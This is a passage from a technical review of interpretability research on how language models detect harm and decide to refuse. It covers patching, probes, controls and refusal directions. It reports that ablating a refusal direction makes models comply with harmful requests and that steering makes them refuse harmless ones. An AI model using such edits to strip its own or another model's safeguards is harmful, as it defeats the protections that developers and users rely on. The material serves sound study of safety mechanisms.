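Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide the effect of components that lower it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched attention heads in the indirect-object task. On the corrupted prompt, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so a head that suppresses that name could lower its probability by at most 0.03. They missed one of two heads known to do this when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit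 difference. Similarly, if the probability of refusing a harmless prompt is already near zero, a component that suppresses refusal will appear to do nothing.

The main weakness of the logit difference is that damage to the model can look like an effect. Suppose a patch into the harmless run of the worked example scrambles the computation and leaves refusal and compliance tokens equally likely. The outcome rises from −4 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5, although the patch carried no information about harm. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the refusal and compliance scores separately. If the compliance score fell and the refusal score did not rise, damage is a likely explanation.

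### Phrase matching and classifiers

Other measures use the text that the model generates. The simplest is phrase matching, in which a program searches the reply for expressions such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". It detects ordinary refusals fairly well, but a reply without such a phrase isn't necessarily compliant. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give examples of non-compliant replies that phrase matching counts as compliance, taken from Llama-3.1-8B after a strong intervention on its internal features. One reply to a harmful request was just the word "the" repeated. Another ignored the illegal part of the request and gave general advice on starting a small business.

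Measuring refusal takes an extra step when models reason before answering. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared several ways of training models to refuse, and had to delete some models' reasoning before classifying the answers as refusals or compliance.

A trained classifier can label replies that contain no stock phrases, but its labels may measure something other than refusal. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels content as safe or unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a refusal of a harmless prompt is safe content, so Llama Guard will correctly label it safe without detecting the over-refusal. They used Llama Guard for replies to harmful prompts and phrase matching for replies to harmless ones.

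Llama Guard can also misclassify incoherent text. Yeo and colleagues report in their main text that it often gives incoherent or irrelevant replies a low risk score, which makes a broken model look as if it still refuses. In an appendix, however, they report that it often flags nonsense as unsafe, which makes a broken model look as if it complied. They switched to a classifier from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, because it checks whether the reply carries out the request.

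Labels can also change without any intervention. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma-2-9B checkpoint twice with the same precision, hardware and software, always choosing the most probable next token. The replies to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. An intervention that changes a similar number of replies may have had no effect.

### Scoring the whole answer

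The logit difference avoids having to classify text, but it measures only the first token of the answer. Yeo and colleagues used "I" as the refusal token, although many helpful answers also begin with "I". When they ranked internal features of Gemma-2-2B by their estimated effect on this token, the top features were often related to creativity or programming syntax. They got more relevant features by first restricting the search to features that resembled the model's refusal direction.

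Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score complete responses instead, in a method they call generative causal mediation. The model first answers both the bomb prompt and the flower prompt, which gives one refusal and one helpful reply. For each head patched into the flower run, the researchers then calculate

score = log P(refusal text) − log P(helpful text).

Both texts are fixed, so the model doesn't generate anything at this stage. The log-probability of each text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched score, but that score is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking of heads.

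A longer text gives more evidence about the answer, but its score also depends more on the topic. If the refusal mentions bombs, a head that carries only the word "bomb" could make that text more probable without making the model more inclined to refuse, and the score alone cannot distinguish this from a stronger inclination to refuse.

To test the rankings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the highest-scoring heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The three tasks were to make a model refuse, flatter less, and write verse. Another language model judged the new replies. A reply counted as a success only if it got top marks for showing the intended change, for relevance and for fluency, which ruled out gibberish. For refusal, the judge rated whether the new reply showed more hesitation than the old one, which is a weaker condition than refusing.

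| Method of choosing heads | Average success over all tasks |
|---|---|
| Patching from the contrasting prompt | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Replacing each head's output with zero | 0.26 |

These are averages over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, so they understate what the best settings achieved. Patching's advantage over probes also varied between models. For refusal in Qwen1.5-14B, patching did clearly better with all three steering methods (for example, 0.46 against 0.20). In OLMo-2-13B, probes did better with two of the three.

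### Replacement values

Choosing heads by replacing their outputs with zero worked no better than choosing them at random. Zero is a poor baseline because it removes everything the component contributes, whether or not that has anything to do with harm. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 12 on a harmful prompt and 10 on a harmless one:

| Replacement in the harmful run | New value | Change |
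|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −12 |
| Mean over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt | 11 | −1 |
| Value from the harmless prompt (resampling) | 10 | −2 |

An attention head's output can be set to zero, replaced with its mean across prompts, or replaced with its value on a second prompt. Only the last option changes the output by the difference between the two prompts. Later layers may depend on the part of the output that stays constant across prompts, so setting the output to zero could disrupt refusal even if the head had no role in detecting harm. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, and recommend values from a second prompt in most situations.

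Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt the prompt. One replaces key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other keeps the words but adds large random noise to their vectors, as in some influential early work on how models recall facts. In GPT-2 XL, the noise method made middle-layer MLPs look two to five times as important for factual recall as word replacement did. In the indirect-object task, the two methods identified different heads.

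Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise produced activations unlike those that occurred in training. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name put an average of 58% of their attention on it. With noise, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide the name-copying heads fully recovered the normal logit difference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave sharper results than noise.

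Refusal experiments can also push a model's inputs or activations outside their normal range. Yeo and colleagues found that removing the last chat-template tokens greatly reduced refusal. They attributed the drop to the unfamiliar input, not to the loss of a refusal signal carried by those tokens. When Nguyen and colleagues added a refusal direction to one version of Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% and then to zero as they increased the steering strength. Steering a single head made the same model repeat one token or the question, so the researchers could not measure its safety reliably.

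Patching from a real prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A head's value from a harmful prompt and the surrounding values from a harmless prompt each occur in normal runs, but they may never occur together.

### Aligning token positions

In a patching experiment, the source and destination positions should play the same role in their prompts. This is easy for the bomb and flower prompts, which differ in a single token. If one prompt has an extra word, every token after it shifts to a later position. Copying position 7 to position 7 might then put information about a verb at the position of a noun.

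Zhang and Nanda replaced words only with others that had the same number of tokens. This keeps token positions aligned but excludes most natural pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Researchers can instead patch only the post-instruction tokens, which line up when counted from the end of the prompt, whatever the request, but they then cannot tell where in the request the model detected harm.

Yeo and colleagues avoided the problem by running the harmful prompt again with the refusal direction removed. They used the resulting activations in place of those from a harmless prompt, so the positions match exactly. However, the replacement activations differ from the originals because the refusal direction was removed, so the experiment relies on the assumption that this direction matters and cannot test it independently.

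The choice of which word to change also matters. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-copying heads when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first mention and the other name. By analogy, changing "bomb" to "flower" and changing "kill" to "stop" could reveal different parts of the refusal mechanism.

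### Choosing layers and positions

As *PatchLens* notes, researchers usually sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting one patch. Some patch several neighbouring layers at once to get a stronger effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that of the sum, respectively. A peak at layer 16 in a joint-patching sweep therefore describes the whole window. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers.

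A small effect can also be misleading, because other components may compensate for the disrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so patching would have shown only about 30% of the original component's effect.

The layers with the largest patching effects aren't necessarily the best ones to steer. Nguyen and colleagues steered a version of Gemma-2-9B towards refusal in two sets of five layers. Steering lowered the rate of harmful compliance by 18.8 percentage points in the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations, compared with 5.8 points in the layers with the largest patching effects.

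### Controls for a refusal study

Suppose an intervention on 20 attention heads raises refusal from 10% to 60%. The heads may carry a harmfulness representation or the refusal decision, but the increase could also have less interesting explanations, each of which needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same number of random components, in the same layers | Any edit of this size at this depth would do it |
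| Random directions of equal norm | Any push of this length would do it |
| A positive control | A null result comes from a fault in the experiment |
| Benign prompts | The model now refuses everything, or can no longer do ordinary tasks |
| Reading the generated text | The measure counts gibberish or evasion as refusal or compliance |
| Confidence intervals over prompts | The result depends on which prompts were drawn |

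Steering randomly chosen components can be effective. On the flattery task, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reached 100% success in one setting by steering a random 3% of the heads. Without that comparison, the same result from a carefully chosen 3% would have looked like evidence that the selection method had found the important heads.

Random directions serve the same purpose when a researcher adds a vector to the activations. They must have the same norm (length) as the vector under test, because a longer vector disrupts the model more. Even then, they may be too weak a comparison, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with anything the model represents. A stricter comparison would use the difference between the mean activations for two harmless topics, rescaled to the same norm.

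A positive control is an intervention that should work if the experiment is set up correctly. In refusal research, one candidate is the late-layer patch of the whole residual stream from the previous section. If it doesn't restore nearly all of the refusal, the code may be patching the wrong position, and a null result for a single head is weak evidence that the head doesn't contribute to refusal.

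The choice of benign prompts determines how strict that control is. A model that has become too cautious may still answer ordinary questions, so detecting the problem requires harmless requests that look suspicious. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluates steering methods on prompts close to each request that a model originally handled badly, and on a general-knowledge test.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrap resampling. They drew 1,000 random sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and recalculated the result for each. One over-refusal rate of 59.6% on 250 prompts had a 95% interval from 54.0% to 65.2%. They also recalculated their rankings of components, which correlated at 0.93 for one version of Gemma-2-9B but at only 0.45 and 0.39 for two others, so the components ranked most important in those two might be quite different with other prompts. The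 intervals apply only to prompts like those in the original set.

### An audit of neuron selectors

Eswar and colleagues applied several of these controls to selectors, methods that rank the parts of a model by importance. Each part was one row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output. Setting the row to zero permanently fixes that number at zero.

They first tested seven selectors on ordinary text. A good selector should do little damage when researchers remove the rows it ranks lowest, and a lot when they remove those it ranks highest. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows:

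| Selector | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |

The first selector gave almost the same ranking every time, but removing the rows it ranked as unimportant wrecked the model, so a stable ranking is not necessarily correct. The other two selectors trace an output back through the network to estimate how much each row contributed to it.

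For refusal, they used 64 pairs of harmful and benign prompts to find rows that pushed the model towards compliance more strongly on the harmful prompt than on the benign one. They penalised rows that mattered for ordinary text, then set the highest-scoring rows to zero to make the model refuse more. The full experiment covered four chat models and five kinds of harm. In each case they tried at least 36 settings and reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of benign prompts.

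In Llama-3.1-8B, the selectors that trace contributions raised refusal of hate and crime requests to between 82% and 95%, with at most 8% of benign prompts refused. To check that the particular rows mattered and not just their layers, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of random rows from each layer, using three random sets for each kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Rows removed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows (average) |
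|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The medical and legal gaps are the hardest to interpret, although they look the most impressive. Removing 10% of the rows cut the model's score on school mathematics problems to about zero, whether the rows were chosen by LRP or at random. The models with randomly chosen rows removed may have refused so rarely because they could no longer write a coherent refusal. The hate and crime results are better evidence, since the edited model still worked reasonably well. But the unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests, more than the model with random rows removed, so part of the hate gap comes from the damage done by random removal.

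Results on benign prompts from the same dataset also understated the edits' side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

The row selection and the classifier that scored the replies both relied on typical refusal openings, so the edit may have taught the model little more than to begin its replies that way. Eswar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect also appeared on harmful requests from another benchmark. However, a model that had learned little more than these openings could use them on new requests too, so a different way of judging the replies would be a stronger test.

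LRP and integrated gradients chose very different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3 to 6% were in both, yet removing either set produced refusal. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the rows are sufficient and specific, but not that they are necessary or unique. The experiment shows that removing the rows can cause refusal, but not that the rows normally mediate the effect of harmful prompts on refusal.

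## What probes show about harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Reading activations from an unmodified model avoids the damage that an edit can cause. It shows what information is present and where, but the evidence is correlational.

### Reading an update to the residual stream

Weng and colleagues measured two properties of every update that an attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream.

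The first is whether the update carries information about harmfulness. For each layer, they trained one probe on the attention updates and another on the MLP updates:

probability of harmful = σ(w·u + b)

Here u is the update, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

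The second property is how far the update moves the model towards refusing. Weng and colleagues took the residual stream just before and just after the update and converted each state into token scores, as if it had come from the last layer. (Researchers call this technique the logit lens.) They then calculated a version of the refusal logit difference:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens).

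An update's refusal writing is the change it makes in refusal evidence. An MLP that raises refusal evidence equally on every prompt is not responding to harm, so each MLP's score is its average refusal writing on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. An MLP that averages 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones scores 2, and one that averages 3 on both scores 0.

### Before and after post-training

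Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their chat versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically raise their AUC. In all 36 models, probes had a higher average AUC on attention updates than on MLP updates, mainly because of the early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there. Adding MLP updates did not, although probes could detect harmfulness in those updates too, so the MLPs were probably repeating information already in the residual stream.

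Refusal writing did change. The total for MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, while the total for attention rose in 12. The writing also became more consistent and more specific to refusal:

| Measure | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23.01% | 63.86% |
| Negative writing as a fraction of positive, MLPs | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing as a fraction of positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
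| Positive writing for refusal tokens relative to comparison tokens, MLPs | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Positive writing for refusal tokens relative to comparison tokens, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The chat models received each prompt inside a chat template and the base models did not, so part of the difference could come from the input. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six pairs, giving both models the same plain text and measuring at the same token. MLP writing was still higher after post-training in all six, but the increase varied. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and only from 0.7 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-9B. The shift to late layers was much less robust, as the share from the last quarter of layers rose in two pairs and fell in four. Stronger refusal writing therefore looks like a general effect of post-training, while its concentration in late layers seems to depend on the chat format.

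The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of late layers because it decodes every layer's state as if it came from the last layer. If a middle layer encodes the decision to refuse in some other form, and a later MLP converts that form into scores for words like "cannot", the logit lens attributes the decision only to the later MLP.

### Refusal writing in reasoning models

In the six reasoning models, the probes' AUC fell during the reasoning, then recovered where the answer began. Just before the first answer token, total MLP refusal writing jumped to a median of 16.76. With reasoning switched off, the MLP median at that position was 13.94, compared with −1.47 for attention, so the jump doesn't require written reasoning.

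The choice of refusal tokens does not explain the jump. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement in two models with three other token lists, two of which they derived from the models' replies. In every case, the value at the start of the answer exceeded the highest value during reasoning by 10 to 26. The choice of list did affect the comparison between modules. MLPs contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four lists, but with one list in Qwen3-8B, attention contributed slightly more, 7.73 to 7.16.

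A more basic limitation is that the measure depends on tokens the model might produce next. In the middle of its reasoning, a model is not about to write "I cannot" or "Here is", even if the refusal is already determined. The jump shows when the model prepares to output a refusal, but the decision could have been stored earlier in a form that these token scores miss.

### The refusal direction and its precursor

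Reblitz-Richardson also compared directions instead of token scores and found that post-training creates much of the refusal mechanism. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction in the chat model had a cosine of 0.155 with a corresponding direction in the base model, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

Estimation noise doesn't account for the low cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts in half and estimated each direction twice, the reliability was 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the cosine only to 0.156. That is still higher than chance would predict. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and random directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations had cosines below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Across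 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form, but its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the refusal direction's cosine of 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the model's representation of moral content. The comparison is uneven because 0.999 measures stability within pretraining. Across post-training, the moral representation's cosine with its earlier form fell to 0.757, which is still far above 0.155. Another difference is that the moral directions come from ordinary text, while the refusal direction comes from the template token where the answer begins. A base model has had little reason to give that token a special role, so some of the change in the refusal direction may reflect what the model learned about the chat format.

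### Why low overlap proves little at the decision position

At the template token where the answer begins, activations vary in surprisingly few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio. To calculate it, a researcher collects activations from many prompts, finds the independent directions along which they vary, and measures the variance λ along each one:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

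The ratio measures the effective number of dimensions along which the activations vary. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and ten others have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2, because the activations vary almost entirely along a single line.

| Model | Participation ratio where the answer begins | Participation ratio in ordinary text |
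|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | over 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | over 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | over 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | – |

Unrelated directions often overlap in a space with about 15 effective dimensions, although a researcher might expect them to be almost orthogonal because the activations have thousands of coordinates. A random direction in that space has an expected overlap of √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 with any three-dimensional subspace.

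This undermines a natural test of whether refusal draws on moral content, which is to measure how much of the refusal direction lies within the subspace of moral directions and take a low value as evidence that it does not. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a known moral direction lies within the span of the other moral directions. At OLMo-3's decision position, the value was 0.40 to 0.47. The 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557, so the test could not detect moral content even where it was known to be present. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the test as invalid at positions with a participation ratio below 30.

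The same reasoning applies to the paper's finding that, at OLMo-3's decision position, the direction for refusing and the direction for judging an action wrong had a cosine of 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson reads this as active separation, but the test could have detected a link only if the cosine had exceeded about 0.46. With 15 equally used dimensions, nearly three in ten pairs of random directions would have a cosine of 0.10 or less in magnitude. The result rules out a strong alignment between refusal and moral judgment, but it isn't evidence that the model actively separates them, because unrelated directions would often produce the same result.

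### The dispute over harm and refusal

Published cosine similarities between harm and refusal directions range from almost 0 to almost 1. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models encode harm and refusal separately, and Reblitz-Richardson reports similar evidence from GPT-OSS-20B. In contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found the directions closely aligned in eight open models.

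| Study | Source of the refusal direction | Cosine with harm direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson, GPT-OSS-20B | End of the request | 0.977 |
| Reblitz-Richardson, GPT-OSS-20B | During the reasoning | 0.49 |
| Reblitz-Richardson, GPT-OSS-20B | A later, downstream position | 0.16 |
| The tool-use study, eight models | Last position before the answer | 0.76–0.97 of the attainable ceiling |

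GPT-OSS-20B alone covers nearly the whole range, so differences between models cannot be the main explanation. Token position, the choice of contrast and estimation noise are better candidates.

The value of 0.977 is the easiest to discount because, as Reblitz-Richardson notes, the two directions at the end of the request come from overlapping groups of prompts. If nearly all the harmful prompts are also the refused ones, subtracting harmless from harmful gives almost the same vector as subtracting accepted from refused.

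The tool-use study avoided this overlap by contrasting harmful with benign requests to get its harm direction, and refused with accepted requests among only the harmful ones to get its refusal direction. However, both directions come from the last position before the answer, where the model's activity may already reflect its decision. In that case, the harm direction can include part of the refusal direction.

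An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model has two orthogonal axes, one for harm and one for refusal. A harmful request adds 1 along the harm axis, and a decision to refuse adds 2 along the refusal axis. The model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Written as (harm, refusal), the differences between groups are:

- harmful − harmless at the end of the request, before any decision: (1, 0)
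- harmful − harmless just before the answer: (1, 2 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.05) = (1, 1.8)
- refused − accepted, among harmful requests just before the answer: (0, 2)

The refusal direction has a cosine of 0 with the first harm direction and 1.8/√(1² + 1.8²) ≈ 0.87 with the second. The model and its two orthogonal axes are the same in both cases, but the harm direction from the later position has a large refusal component. If the model refused only half of the harmful requests, the second cosine would drop to 0.67.

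The tool-use results may show the same pattern. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest alignment, 0.76 and 0.78 of the ceiling, and also refused the fewest harmful requests when they had tools, about 30% and 10%. Based on the example, we would expect lower alignment where harm and refusal coincide less often, but two models are only weak evidence for this.

Noise lowers the cosine between two estimated directions, because even two estimates of the same direction do not match exactly. The tool-use study corrects for this by reporting the cosine as a fraction of a ceiling. For comparisons of harm directions, the ceiling is the cosine between two estimates from separate halves of the data. If the ceiling for harm against refusal works the same way, it could be well below 1, since some models accepted very few harmful requests in conversation, which left few examples for the refusal contrast.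 The uncorrected cosines would then be lower than the reported 0.76 to 0.97.

Noise is unlikely to explain the cosine of 0.16. For noise to reduce even a true cosine of 0.76 to that value, the ceiling would have to be about 0.2, which would make the estimated directions nearly useless. But the harm direction in GPT-OSS-20B separates harmful from harmless requests by five standard deviations.

The cosine between two directions also depends on the scale of individual coordinates. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in activations, so it can dominate a raw cosine. Reblitz-Richardson divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions in such models. In GPT-OSS-20B, this lowered the cosine during reasoning from 0.57 to 0.49, a small change compared with the effect of position.

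Differences in position and contrast can therefore explain most of the disagreement. The high cosines are compatible with two separate variables that coincide on most prompts. The low cosines are compatible with a harm signal that the model later converts into a different refusal signal. To settle this, researchers would need to estimate both directions at every position from the same prompts, including enough harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

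Weng and colleagues compared the two signals by testing how well a classifier could use them, rather than by measuring angles. They reduced each prompt to one average harmfulness score from attention and one average refusal-writing score from MLPs. The classifier used these scores to decide which safety or helpfulness reminder, if any, to add to the prompt. Across eight models, the average error rate was 43.0% with the harmfulness score, 41.4% with the refusal score and 39.3% with both. Compared with the better single score for each model, using both lowered the error rate by 1.5 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1). Most of what the two scores contribute to this task overlaps, although they are not interchangeable.

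### What a shared topic can hide

Differences in topic and format between harmful and harmless prompt sets can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If all the harmful prompts are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, a probe could score perfectly by detecting commands, and testing it on held-out prompts from the same two sets would not expose the mistake.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried to remove such differences by building 213 groups of four similarly worded prompts on the same topic. In each group, one prompt calls for a refusal on safety grounds, and a second is a slightly edited, harmless version. For example, a request for a phone number might name a private person in one version and an acceptable target in the other. The other two prompts form a similar pair, but here the reason to decline is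 that the model cannot know the answer, for instance because the person is fictional.

On these safety pairs, probes reached 82 to 86% accuracy in six models. Wang and colleagues' probes exceeded 98% on familiar data. The gap doesn't measure how much ordinary probes rely on topic, because the studies used different models and prompts, and closely matched requests may also be harder to judge. But the lower figure shows how well a probe does when most of the easy cues are missing.

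Even when prompts are matched by topic, harmfulness can still be confounded with refusal. Son and colleagues kept only groups in which all six models refused the prompts they should refuse and answered the others. Every harmful prompt in the final set was therefore refused, so a probe for harm would get the same score as a probe for refusal.

The knowledge-based refusals provide a partial check on whether the safety probes detect harm. The direction for refusing on safety grounds and the direction for declining from ignorance had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where each model's two directions were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. Since a question about a fictional person is not harmful, much of what separates the safety pairs must be something other than harm, most likely the act of declining. Probes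 trained on knowledge-based refusals did poorly on safety refusals, with 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They may have relied on cues such as made-up names, which are absent from the safety prompts.

### Readable information and the model's decision

A probe's success shows that a simple classifier can detect harmfulness in the model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, harmfulness is already readable in the base models, but their MLPs write much less refusal evidence in response to it.

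The tool-use study found a similar gap within single chat models. The researchers presented the same harmful tasks either in ordinary conversation or with software tools and an instruction to use them. With tools, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Directions estimated from the tool version still detected harmfulness, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.92. Among tasks with equal scores along a harm direction, the models still refused less often with tools, especially for tasks that scored as less harmful. The researchers concluded that tools change how a model converts harm into refusal rather than how well it detects harm.

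That conclusion assumes that equal scores mean the model represents equal harm. The harm directions from the two versions had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71, so the components that determine refusal may receive a different signal from the one the researchers measured. Moving to tools also shifted activations no further along the harm direction than along typical random directions. The study shows that a model may not refuse even when harmfulness can be read from its activations, but it is less conclusive about which step changed.

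A low cosine between two directions is weak evidence that they carry unrelated information, because they can still share a component that reliably distinguishes the groups. In the same data, the conversational and tool directions in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine of 0.22, yet the tool direction separated harmful from benign conversations with an AUC of 0.923, almost as well as the conversational direction's 0.947.

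A low cosine also says little about cause and effect. Consider a single MLP neuron that responds to the component of an activation x along a harm direction h, and then adds a multiple of a refusal direction r to the residual stream:

update = r × max(0, h·x − threshold)

If h and r are orthogonal, their cosine is 0, even though the neuron's contribution to refusal depends entirely on harm. We would expect this if wording affects refusal through a harmfulness representation, as in the first of the four causal graphs. But the cosine would also be 0 if harm and refusal had no causal connection. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the activation along h and see whether the activation along r changes too.

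## Removing and adding single directions

Changing the activity along a direction tests whether that activity affects refusal, which a cosine cannot do. Let r̂ be a refusal direction scaled to length 1. The component of an activation x along it, r̂·x, is a single number. In the terms of causal mediation analysis, that number is the mediator and the rest of the activation belongs to the bypass. Researchers change the number in three ways:

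- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: x′ = x + αr̂
- Directional ablation removes the component: x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂
- Patching along the direction replaces the component with its value p on another prompt: x′ = x + (p − r̂·x)r̂

Only patching uses values that the mediator takes on real prompts, so only patching measures the NIE and the PIE. The other two approximate them, sometimes poorly. Suppose the component averages 5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, and take a harmful prompt on which it is 7:

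| Intervention | New value of the component |
|---|---|
| Patching from a typical harmless prompt | 1 |
| Steering by −4, the average difference | 3 |
| Directional ablation | 0 |

Ablation sets the component to zero, which here is below its usual harmless value. If the harmless average were −3, zero would be 3 above it. Zero has no special meaning along such a direction or for the output of an attention head.

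### One direction in 13 chat models

Later studies of refusal directions build on a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues. It covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful instructions came from four safety datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general fine-tuning dataset. The researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose among candidate vectors. The chosen vector had to control refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

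They then ran two tests on new prompts. In the first, they ablated the direction throughout each model and gave the model 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these. The ablated models refused fewer, and a safety classifier judged more of their replies unsafe, so the models were doing more than omitting refusal phrases. In the second, they added the vector at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

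The result's main strength is that it holds across 13 models of different sizes from different developers. Their safety training also differs, since some developers used preference optimisation and others fine-tuning. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model's training.

Evidence that refusal directions are necessary for refusal is less consistent in later models. Reblitz-Richardson ablated these directions less extensively in three models and measured how often they refused harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. Llama may have other mechanisms for refusal, or the ablation may have missed part of the signal.

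The effect of ablation also depends on how it is implemented. A second form of ablation in OLMo-3, at a different layer, raised refusal from 62% to 78%. It turned 33 of the model's 38 answers into refusals and 17 of its 62 refusals into answers. All the changed replies were coherent, and ablating five random directions changed none of the decisions. The refusal direction therefore influenced the decisions, but removing it did not reduce refusal overall. This may be because ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, which raises it on prompts where it is negative and lowers it where it is positive. Ablation can therefore push some prompts towards refusal and others away from it.

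### What the direction could represent

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal says nothing about what the direction encodes. As with probes, the contrast set is ambiguous, because the harmful instructions are also the ones that the model refuses. Selecting the vector by its effect on refusal does not help, since a vector that encodes harmfulness and one that encodes the decision to decline could both pass. The two tests have the same ambiguity:

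| What the direction represents | Refusal after ablation | Refusal after addition | Does adding it make the model judge a harmless request harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| The refusal decision | Falls | Rises | No |
| Alarming wording | Falls | Rises | Only if the judgment depends on wording |

The text of a refusal cannot establish whether the model judged the request harmful. After Arditi and colleagues added the vector, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that yoga can be dangerous. That explanation, like the apology over the Python question, is weak evidence of such a judgment.

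Reblitz-Richardson tested whether ablating the direction also affects moral judgment by asking the three models to judge 48 scenarios before and after ablation. Accuracy stayed within the range that random ablations produced in OLMo-3 (75% before, 79% after) and Qwen2.5 (87.5% before, 81.2% after). In Llama-3.1, it fell from 75% to 60.4% (seven scenarios), while random ablations of the same size left it at about 74.7%. Llama therefore seems to use some of the information in this direction to judge right and wrong. This is only indirect evidence about harmfulness, because judging a scenario is a different task from judging whether a request is harmful.

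### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

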